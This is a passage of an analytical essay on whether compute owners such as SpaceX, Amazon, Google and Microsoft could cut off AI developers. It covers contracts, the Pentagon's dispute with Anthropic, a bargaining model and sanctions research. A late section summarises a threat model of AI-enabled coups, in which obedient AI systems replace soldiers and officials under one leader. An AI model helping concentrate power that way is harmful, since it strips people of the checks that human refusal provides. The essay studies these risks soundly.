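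An American company could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States. One condition for approval, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, is that the country cannot compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their service. The United States did that in June 2024, when it barred Americans from providing cloud services for certain business software to Russia. Bleu might qualify for level 3 through its French owners, but it would presumably fail level 4 because Microsoft develops its software.

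None of the levels covers hardware. A European provider could reach level 4 while running on American accelerators, but it could buy more of them only if the US government allowed it.

Nearly every provider that sells to the public sector would have to meet level 1. The higher levels would apply only to services that help preserve public order, and only where national governments' risk assessments called for them. Partly for that reason, Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the law to preserve the status quo. They have a point, since a government that wants to keep its Microsoft contract can assess the risk as low. Public buyers would also have to favour European technology when comparing bids, but the proposal suggests giving this at most 15 of 120 points, according to Inside Global Tech.

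The opposite complaint is that the law goes too far. The European Parliament briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The briefing was last updated on 18 November, when the law was still a proposal. The rules do discriminate by ownership, but ownership determines whose sanctions a provider must obey. A more practical worry is that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud while they wait for the risk assessments.

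A law also can't create good alternatives by itself. According to the European Commission, European providers hold 15 percent of their home market, down from 29 percent in 2017, while three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70 percent. Russia's domestic clouds grew quickly after Western companies stopped taking new customers, but European providers still have to compete with the hyperscalers for customers.

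### How dependent governments remain

Britain has left the EU, so neither the Data Act nor the proposed levels protect its public bodies at home. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) describes a Computer Weekly analysis that found 95 percent of central and local public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud in 2023/24. When the analysis included software that runs on those clouds, the figure was 99 percent of more than 1,100 organisations.

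These percentages show how widespread the dependence is but not how deep, because a council that keeps one old archive on Azure counts the same as a hospital that runs its patient records there. Spending is a better guide to depth. Of the £17.7 billion the bodies spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. Britain's competition regulator found that AWS and Microsoft had entrenched market power, but it chose voluntary commitments over binding rules.

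Allied governments are also still moving sensitive work to American providers. In September 2026 AWS became the first hyperscaler approved to handle information marked "NATO Restricted", the alliance's lowest classification grade (Kelly, 2026, *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*). Members can store this information in any AWS region in a NATO country, including the seven in mainland Europe, though the location would make little difference if the US issued a sanctions order.

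## Could a compute owner cut off an AI developer or deployer?

An AI developer can copy its most valuable possession to another provider in about half an hour. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that the developer sets by training. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes to store, the whole model is 2 terabytes. Over a 10-gigabit connection, copying it takes:

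(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A half-trained model takes longer to copy, because the developer also has to save the figures that the training program uses to make its next adjustments. With a common method, the total is about 14 bytes per parameter, so copying would take a little over three hours. The training text could take another day. Most developers could probably copy everything out within the notice that Amazon gave Parler.

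The customer would then need somewhere to run the model. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of a 2-terabyte model takes 25 of them, and serving millions of people takes many copies. Parler needed only ordinary servers, and dozens of firms had enough to spare if they were willing to host it. A large AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and very few companies have that many.

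### How scarce accelerators are

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran short of compute in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) adds that the shortage led to usage limits that frustrated customers.

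The shortage also shows up in prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the company's filings, calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

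A developer can still find replacements quickly if someone happens to have idle chips. In May 2026 Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which gave it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. The chips were available because SpaceX's AI business had moved its training to a newer site. A developer planning for a cutoff could not count on similar capacity being free.

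### Training, serving and calling a model

The damage from a cutoff depends on what the customer was using the accelerators for.

Losing machines during training delays a developer. If it has saved its progress elsewhere, it can resume from there once it finds new accelerators. If it loses half its machines, the rest of the training takes about twice as long. The delay could be serious for a company racing its competitors, but its customers wouldn't notice for months.

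Serving a finished model is more urgent, since users get errors or long waits as soon as the machines stop. It also takes a smaller share of the computing than one might expect. Anthropic's cost of serving its customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Its total computing and infrastructure costs were 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion, by the figures in Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Serving therefore accounted for roughly a quarter, and most of the rest presumably went on research and training. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than the total, so that figure probably includes other research costs.)

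On those proportions, Anthropic could lose half its computing power and still serve its customers by stopping most of its research. It would fall behind, but it would not go offline as Parler did. Moving work to the remaining chips would take some effort, because Anthropic uses several chip designs and software written for one doesn't automatically run on another. Anthropic has spent years building a system that assigns each job to the chips that suit it, including Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's.

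A small AI deployer is easy to cut off, but it can replace what it lost fairly easily. Suppose an insurance firm summarises claims by sending them to a model through AWS. It rents no accelerators, and AWS can stop its access in seconds under a standard contract. The firm is too small to negotiate, and AWS would lose little income by cutting it off. If the model is Claude, the firm may be able to get it from another cloud, since several offer it. It can also adapt its instructions to a different model and test the results. If it used an open model, it could rent a few dozen accelerators and run its own copy, even in a shortage.

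Small deployers are therefore the easiest AI customers to cut off and the easiest to move to another provider, while large developers are the hardest on both counts. A large deployer that has built its product around one model on one cloud is in between, because it may have to rewrite and retest thousands of instructions to switch.

### Who rents from whom

Anthropic's dependence is the best documented, because in October 2026 it published the registration statement that an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Zinner summarises Anthropic's contracts with the three hyperscalers, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the newer minimum payments from an amended version of the statement. For the others, the main sources are SpaceX's filings and press reports. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) describes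 Google's contract, and *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes the contract of Reflection AI, a smaller developer.

| Developer | Rents from | Known terms | Does the owner hold shares in the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion, used or not | Yes, capped at 14.99 percent |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, used or not | Yes, capped at 12 percent |
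| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, used or not | Yes |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029, but either side can leave from early 2027 | None reported |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, among others | About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in one set of accounts | Yes |
| Google | SpaceX, on top of its own data centres | $920 million a month, and Google can leave from 2027 | None reported |
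| Reflection AI | SpaceX | $150 million a month through 2029 | None reported |

The OpenAI figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI has been adding other suppliers, and Fortune reported in May 2026 that construction had begun on a giant data centre in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX all develop models and own data centres. Google still pays SpaceX about $11 billion a year for more computing capacity. If SpaceX cut it off, Google would slow down, but its existence wouldn't be threatened.

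Anthropic can end its contracts with the hyperscalers only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Zinner describes when Anthropic may leave, but not when a supplier may suspend it. Amazon's standard terms allowed it to suspend Parler immediately for a breach. Anthropic promised $110 billion, so it was in a much better position to negotiate than Parler and had strong reason to ask for more protection.

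Google and Amazon can't use their large shareholdings in Anthropic to order it to change its behaviour. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carry no votes except where the law requires them. A trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

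Their loans and promised investments may matter more. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, on conditions that include revenue targets and terms in some of Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. So if Anthropic lost a large block of machines, it might also miss the targets it must meet to get this money, just when it needed to replace the machines.

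Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It is now setting up Anthropic Direct, under which partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the chips for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Other companies will still own the machines, but a partner such as Broadcom, which designs chips and leases equipment to Anthropic, has no leading AI model of its own to favour.

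### SpaceX's right to take its chips back

The SpaceX contracts come closest to giving an owner a simple way to cut off a leading developer. They began with an odd partnership with Anthropic, since Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal and his company develops Grok, a competing model.

At first Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reported in headlines as nearly $45 billion in total. But either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk then described it as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes his reason: "we might need the compute back at some point".

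The two companies had greatly enlarged the deal by October. Anthropic expected to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026, when SpaceX was due to have delivered all the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the 90-day clause survived, but that both sides must wait longer before using it. Neither side can give notice under the first agreement until January 2027, or under the second until March. SpaceX could therefore have all its machines back by the end of May 2027.

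SpaceX would not have to give a reason for cutting Anthropic off. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". Leaving does not require a breach, a complaint or a finding about how Anthropic used the machines.

Musk also claimed a broader right in May, when he wrote that SpaceX would rent to AI companies that were taking the right steps but could reclaim its machines if a company's AI did things that "harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

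It is unclear whether the contract contains such a right. Musk's statement was a public post, and SpaceX concluded that it did not have to file the agreements publicly. If the right exists, it matters most before January 2027, while SpaceX can't use the ordinary exit. After that, SpaceX can leave for any reason without proving that a chatbot harmed humanity, so the right would add little except a faster exit.

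Losing SpaceX would hurt Anthropic badly. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its total computing costs. Most of that probably went to SpaceX, whose largest customer paid it $5.03 billion in the same three months. SpaceX doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg reported that it is Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, the bill would rise to $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total computing costs in the third quarter. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power is smaller than its share of the cost, because short-term capacity is more expensive.

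Ninety days is long enough to move any model and rewrite a lot of software, but it may not be enough to find a few hundred thousand accelerators. Anthropic has signed contracts for far more capacity, but about $213.8 billion of its commitments can still be cancelled or depend on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a supplier raising money or getting a permit. It expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that sum before October 2027. SpaceX could end its agreement months before most of this capacity arrives.

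Anthropic may well be the one to end the contract. It has said it plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier it drops. The 90-day clause lets Anthropic get out of an expensive contract, and is a danger to Anthropic only if SpaceX uses it first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

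The best evidence on how compute owners treat an AI developer under political attack comes from a dispute the American government started with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still forbade them to use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

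President Trump and Hegseth announced several punishments the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

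Federal rules describe a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system or spy through it. Former defence officials protested that the government was taking a tool meant for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow and using it against an American firm that had refused to remove safeguards.

The scope of the label mattered a great deal to the cloud providers because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the American military. If the Pentagon could have barred its contractors from all business with Anthropic, each company would have had to choose between its defence work and one of its largest AI customers. Anthropic would have risked losing three of its main suppliers at once, without the government ordering any of them to cut off service.

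Amodei said the official notice was narrower and covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" a customer's military contracts. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude to non-defence customers, and AWS helped its defence customers switch to other models.

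Microsoft cut off Amsterdam Trade Bank weeks before it had to, but with Anthropic it looked for the narrowest reading of the rule and followed that.

Part of the explanation is legal. Breaking American sanctions can mean prison, while a company that misread the Pentagon's label mainly risked losing its defence contracts. Money probably mattered at least as much. The bank was a small customer, but Microsoft owned part of Anthropic and expected tens of billions of dollars from it. A provider's lawyers are likely to work harder on an argument for keeping a customer like that.

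Other contractors had less to lose by complying. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. Since Lockheed, a deployer, had good alternatives, the ability to cut off its access to Claude gave nobody much power over it.

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it also had an alternative supplier. Within hours of the first announcement, OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified military work. OpenAI said it had sought similar limits on surveillance and weapons, and later had to amend the agreement.

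The label did not cripple Anthropic either. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude that week, many apparently in sympathy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter. It lost military customers and some contractors, but it kept the machines it needed to serve everyone else.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal powers. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the supply chain risk designation before her was illegal. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she concluded that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation".

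The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

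On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, but the conflict between the two courts also makes a rehearing more likely.

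The Washington ruling could also matter to cloud providers. The majority accepted that a government may exclude a supplier because it fears the supplier will withhold something later. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it has disabled services in Israel on that ground. An American defence secretary could make a similar argument for excluding a cloud provider with such a policy. But replacing Azure throughout the Pentagon would be far harder than replacing Claude, so a threat to exclude Microsoft would be less believable.

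### What the November outage reached

AI companies also depend on Microsoft for office services, as an accidental outage in November 2026 showed. On 12 November, Microsoft's email, Teams and other office services failed for many users. A recent server update and a software bug caused the failure while an unrelated problem had already reduced capacity. The outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

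The Microsoft outage disrupted connectors at OpenAI and Anthropic, the software that lets an AI model read and use a customer's Microsoft email and files. This is not proof that leading AI models stop working when Microsoft's services do. Securities Times (2026), in *微软突发，大面积宕机*, reported that OpenAI warned of failed connections and tools, and that Anthropic traced its trouble to an upstream supplier. Neither article reports that the companies lost any of the accelerators they rent from Microsoft.

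The outage is therefore weak evidence about rented computing, but better evidence about deployment. An AI assistant that can't open its user's calendar or documents is much less useful at work, no matter how much computing power it has. Microsoft sells a competing assistant, Copilot, so it could have a commercial reason to limit its competitors' connectors. It could do this without cutting off any rented computing, and moving a model to another cloud would not help because the customer's files would still be with Microsoft. However, Copilot failed in the same outage, and Microsoft's business customers would object strongly if it blocked tools they had chosen.

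### What would hold an owner back

Cutting off a leading AI developer would cost a compute owner far more than any of the earlier cutoffs did. Railway's bill was a negligible share of Google's revenue. SpaceX got 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue from the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, and *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers together now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.

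Cutting off a developer would cost some compute owners more because they also own shares in it. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. If it cut Anthropic off, it would lose a customer and part of the value of its investment, and Google would be in the same position.

But lost revenue deters an owner from cutting off a customer only if nobody else wants the machines. SpaceX told the regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage". SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on the contract and so did not have to file it. Finding new customers for $3.1 billion of computing a month might be harder than it claimed. Still, Google apparently wants more computing, and SpaceX could use the rest for Grok.

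Scarcity therefore strengthens the owner's position by making it harder for the developer to find other compute and easier for the owner to find another customer. If demand for AI fell, or new data centres opened faster than expected, Anthropic could replace SpaceX in weeks, and SpaceX might struggle to fill its data centres. The same 90-day clause could give leverage to SpaceX in 2027 and to Anthropic a year or two later.

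An owner that develops its own models has a motive to deny compute to a competitor, but every other owner has a motive to take that competitor on as a customer. If SpaceX gave Anthropic notice, Amazon would welcome the extra business, provided it had the chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it has spread its work across several suppliers, but warns that a signed contract is not the same as a building with power and permits.

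An owner could also do a lot of damage without cutting anyone off. A developer whose compute use is growing rapidly needs more machines every quarter, so a supplier can hurt it by delivering late, or by refusing the next order and keeping the new chips for itself. To outsiders this would look like an ordinary shortage, and the developer might never be able to prove otherwise. I expect a company in Anthropic's position is more likely to face this than a sudden suspension, since the supplier would still collect rent for everything it had already delivered.

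A joint cutoff would be much more dangerous. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, of which $389.9 billion, or about 82 percent, was with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. If all four withdrew, the smaller providers could not come close to replacing them, and Anthropic would have to shut down most of its service even if it had kept copies of its models.

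The four could each cut off a developer independently, without the coordination that antitrust law would probably forbid. Parler's potential hosts each turned it down separately because they all feared the same bad publicity. Something similar could happen to an AI developer if its model played a part in a disaster, or if a government used sanctions or export controls against it. Anthropic's suppliers kept serving it during its dispute with the Pentagon because they had invested too much in the company to drop it over a rule that their lawyers could read narrowly. Suppliers might make less effort to find such a reading for Reflection AI, which pays SpaceX about a twentieth of what Anthropic does.

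## How much can be inferred from the cases that became public?

No compute owner is publicly known to have cut off a leading AI developer. Owners may have little power over developers, or a private warning may always have been enough. The public record would look the same either way. The political cutoffs raise the same difficulty, which a small bargaining model helps to explain.

### A simple bargaining model

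Suppose a provider tells a customer to change something or lose its service. Four amounts matter:

- **D** is what the customer would lose in a cutoff, allowing for the best replacement it could get.
- **K** is what the customer would lose by giving way.
- **P** is what the provider would lose by acting, for instance through lost fees, lawsuits and worried customers.
- **R** is what the provider would lose by not acting, for instance through bad publicity, resignations or trouble with a government.

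A customer gives way if it believes the threat and D is greater than K. The provider will carry out the threat if R is greater than P.

Suppose a firm runs face recognition software on rented machines, and its provider wants it to drop a police contract worth $5 million (K). Being cut off would cost the firm $12 million in lost sales and engineering work (D). The provider would lose $2 million by cutting the firm off (P) and $3 million by keeping it, because some of the provider's engineers would resign (R). Its threat to cut the firm off is therefore credible, so the firm drops the contract and the dispute may never become public.

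In practice the firm has to guess at P and R. If it thinks the chance of a cutoff is q, it gives way only when:

q × D > K

Here q has to be above 5/12, or about 42 percent. If the firm thinks the chance is only 30 percent, it expects to lose 0.3 × $12 million = $3.6 million by refusing. That is less than the contract is worth, so it refuses. The provider then cuts it off, the firm loses $12 million, and the press reports the cutoff.

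Both companies would have done better to settle than to end up with a cutoff. A cutoff that follows a threat therefore suggests that one side misjudged the other, or that the customer would have lost even more by giving way. A customer may also refuse a small demand because it expects a larger one later.

### Threats that left no cutoff

Public cutoffs are a poor measure of leverage because when a threat works, there is no cutoff to observe. A public cutoff means either that a threat failed or that nobody made one. Among the best-known cases, only Parler's clearly followed complaints that the customer could have satisfied. Google wanted nothing from Railway, and Amsterdam Trade Bank could not have changed its behaviour to get off the American sanctions list in time.

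A few threats have become public even though no cutoff followed. In August 2018 Microsoft gave Gab, a social network popular with the far right, 48 hours to deal with two antisemitic posts or lose its hosting on Azure. Gab published the warning and said a cutoff would take it offline for weeks or months, GeekWire (2018) reported. Gab had far more to lose from a cutoff than from the removal of two posts, and the posts came down the same day. Gab's founder said the network had deleted them, according to Axios' *Microsoft could suspend cloud hosting for Gab* (2018), while GeekWire reported that their author had done it himself.

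That same year, Amazon threatened to immediately suspend the messaging app Signal from CloudFront, its service for delivering web content. Several Middle Eastern governments were blocking Signal, which had been disguising its traffic as visits to Google so that a censor would have to block Google too. When Google moved to stop this, Signal planned to use Souq.com, a site owned by Amazon, instead. The threat is public because Signal published it in *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018). Signal denied breaking the rules. Because Amazon also changed CloudFront to stop the disguise from working for anyone, it is impossible to tell what the threat alone would have achieved.

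The closest example involving AI comes from an app store. In January 2026 Apple privately threatened to remove Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people were using to make sexualised fake images of real women. Apple rejected the first fix and accepted a later one, but to most outsiders it seemed to have done nothing. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* (2026) explains that the threat came to light through a letter to three senators, which NBC News obtained. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes an earlier letter in which senators publicly accused Apple and Google of failing to act. Such pressure raises R.

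These examples show that private threats happen and can work. We can infer little from them about how often threats happen or work. We can also infer little about whether a provider could win a concession its customer cared about deeply, because Microsoft and Apple both asked for much less than they could take away.

### The evidence from economic sanctions

Political scientists have the same problem with sanctions between countries. For years they mostly studied sanctions that governments had imposed, and concluded that sanctions rarely work. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argued that they were missing most of the successes, because a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they are imposed.

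To test this, he needed disputes with recorded threats, so he used American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, where official procedures make threats explicit. He counted a dispute as a success only if the other country substantially changed its behaviour, rather than just promising to.

| Aim of the threat | Ended without sanctions | Success rate | Sanctions imposed | Success rate |
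|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Better labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Of the 115 successes, 90 (78 percent) came without any sanctions being imposed, so a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have missed them. Counting threats also raises the number of cases. One standard list had five cases of Russia imposing sanctions in the 1990s, while Drezner counted 39 Russian uses or threats of sanctions over the same period.

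A larger study, *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021), found a much smaller gap. Of the 625 threats it examined from between 1945 and 2005, only 134 worked before sanctions began. Another 285 led to sanctions, and 93 of those sanctions worked. The remaining 206 neither worked nor led to sanctions, though some may have ended in a compromise. So 39 percent of the threats that ended without sanctions succeeded, compared with 33 percent of the sanctions imposed.

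Some of the cloud providers' hidden threats probably failed, since a threat also leaves no cutoff when the customer refuses to comply and the provider doesn't follow through. Even with threats included, economic sanctions are an unreliable tool. In slides from January 2026, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, Drezner (2026) described their record across five datasets as "statistical mediocrity".

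The role of D in the model has decent support. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, found that threats worked much better when the target stood to lose more. But Morgan and Kobayashi doubt that the two sides bargain as such models assume, because they found that a government's threats worked less well when it cared more about the issue. The models imply the opposite, since a government that cares more is more willing to act.

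Their explanation is that most of the cost of sanctions comes from adjusting to them. Once firms in the target country have found new suppliers and customers, lifting the sanctions is worth little to them. Cloud customers adjust too, as Railway and Parler did, so a provider's leverage is greatest just before a cutoff, when outsiders are also least likely to know about the dispute.

Morgan and Kobayashi also point out that a government has to make its own companies obey sanctions, and some companies evade them. A cloud provider can disable a customer's logins itself, so its threats may be more believable than a government's, but nobody seems to have collected the data to check.

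Records of threats also miss customers who avoid offending their provider without ever being warned. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, similarly found that sanctions failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that the prospect of sanctions deterred other countries from starting one. An AI developer that drops a product to avoid annoying the company it rents compute from would leave just as little trace as those countries.

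Providers may also avoid making threats they expect to fail, as Drezner notes of governments. Microsoft never publicly threatened to withdraw Israel's Office licences, perhaps because it expected to lose the argument or the customer. If providers often hold back for this reason, their leverage will look greater than it is when judged by the threats they do make.

### Other gaps in the record

Only about a dozen cutoffs have become well known. Such a small number makes any estimate uncertain but does not bias it, and one very different case could change it substantially.

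Many of the customers were unpopular, weak or both. Amazon lost little by cutting off Parler because few other customers wanted to defend it, and Amazon would be less free to drop a hospital or a newspaper. Parler was also unusually easy to hurt. The Unit 8200 case makes providers look weaker than they usually are, because few customers have an army's money or could move thousands of terabytes within days.

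It is also hard to separate one provider's power from that of other companies. Fortune (2018) reported that by November 2018 Gab had lost its domain registrar GoDaddy, the payment companies Stripe and PayPal, and its cloud host Joyent, while Apple and Google were already keeping its app out of their stores. Attributing all the damage to Joyent would exaggerate the host's power. Similarly, Walentek and colleagues cite evidence that countries imposing sanctions together get better results than one acting alone.

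Negotiated contracts are also mostly missing from the public record, since outsiders can usually read only a provider's standard terms. Relying on those terms exaggerates the provider's power over customers that negotiate, as Israel did, though a private contract could also give the provider extra rights.

Much of the evidence comes from leaks or from customers who chose to complain. Gab and Signal hoped for sympathy, but a bank that lost its email for an afternoon would probably keep it quiet. The record therefore understates how often cutoffs happen. It also makes providers look more responsive to the press than they are, because it omits abuses that journalists never discovered and providers never acted on.

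### Compute ownership in arguments about AI and power

Many people who worry about AI and concentrated power worry more about how compute could be used than about it being withheld. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is a detailed example. It notes that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and argues that AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people and obey a single leader.

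Compute matters at several points in this argument:

- With enough of it, Forethought estimates, one company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system by 2030.
- Rising costs may leave only a few organisations able to develop the best models.
- An organisation that gets ahead could buy more chips and stay ahead.
- A government might combine the country's computing power in a single project.
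- Inside a project, senior people could direct more computing power to their own work.

Forethought most fears leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. This group does not include companies that only rent out machines. Renting out a data centre gives the owner some control over who uses it, but does not give the owner a workforce of obedient AI systems.

Cutting off a competitor could still help with such a plan if the owner develops its own models. If SpaceX took back the machines it rents to Anthropic and used them for Grok, it would have more computing power under its own control.

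The same power could help prevent a coup. Forethought wants AI companies to write limits on government use into their contracts, and argues that a government can't change such terms by itself. But a company needs to be able to withdraw service if the government ignores those terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that one supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon quickly found another supplier. Forethought also advises governments to buy military AI from several providers. This would reduce the risk of one company secretly controlling the systems, but it would also make any one company's refusal easier to ignore.

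Few sceptics seem to have written about compute ownership specifically. Their most relevant argument is that AI capabilities spread too quickly for anyone to keep exclusive control of them. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. The post is not very reassuring, though, because it also predicts that the spread of these abilities will let smaller groups cause serious political disruption.

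Forethought argues that companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and that a few months could be an enormous lead once AI speeds up its own development. A small group could use an open model on a few dozen accelerators to attack a power company, but it would need data centres to replace a civil service. Compute owners could therefore keep much of their advantage even if good models spread.

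Another possible objection is that data centres are on some country's territory, where they need electricity and permits and police can enter them. This objection is strong for companies today, but it would be weaker in Forethought's scenarios, where the person seizing power already controls automated weapons or the government itself.

### Four different powers

Arguments about compute owners can go wrong by treating several powers as one.

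| Power | What it would let an owner do | What the cutoffs reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| Denying service | Stop a customer from using the machines | Direct evidence, though mostly from failed threats or cases without one |
| Directing use | Decide what work the machines or the customer's models do | Very little, since customers chose their own work |
| Reading data | Look at a customer's files, requests or models | Little, since Microsoft avoided opening the Israeli ministry's files |
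| Governing | Make and enforce binding rules for the public | Almost nothing |

Amazon could take Parler offline, and Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's storage. But Amazon could not make Parler's users support a different politician, and Microsoft had no say over which calls the unit recorded or what the army did with them. Apple came closest to governing when it made Parler hide certain posts on iPhones, but the only penalty it could impose was removing Parler from its store.

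One company can hold more than one of these powers. Google rents out machines, but it also runs its own models on them and decides what those models do. Parler's case doesn't help us judge how Google might use its power over those models. Google's internal rules would be better evidence, such as those on who can give its most capable models an instruction without anyone else seeing it.

### Evidence that would help

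Drezner made progress by finding disputes in which official procedures had put the threats on record. Something similar would be useful for cloud providers:

- **Suspension notices.** Each provider could publish how many warnings it sent, on what grounds, and how many customers complied, left or lost service. Ordinary fraud and unpaid bills should be counted separately, because they would otherwise swamp the political cases.
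- **Private demands.** Lawmakers could ask providers for demands they made of political organisations, governments and AI developers, including demands they later dropped. Apple's letter about Grok suggests that this can work.
- **Government requests.** Providers could disclose when an official asked about a customer shortly before a cutoff. A record like that would have helped to settle why Amazon dropped WikiLeaks.
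- **Contract terms.** Large customers could publish the clauses on suspension and notice without revealing prices. For AI developers, the most useful detail would be whether an owner may take its machines back over how a model behaves.
- **Tests of leaving.** Customers could record how long it takes to restore a service elsewhere. Britain would first need a better list of what its public bodies use, since Stan reports that central government cannot fully see inside the systems they depend on.

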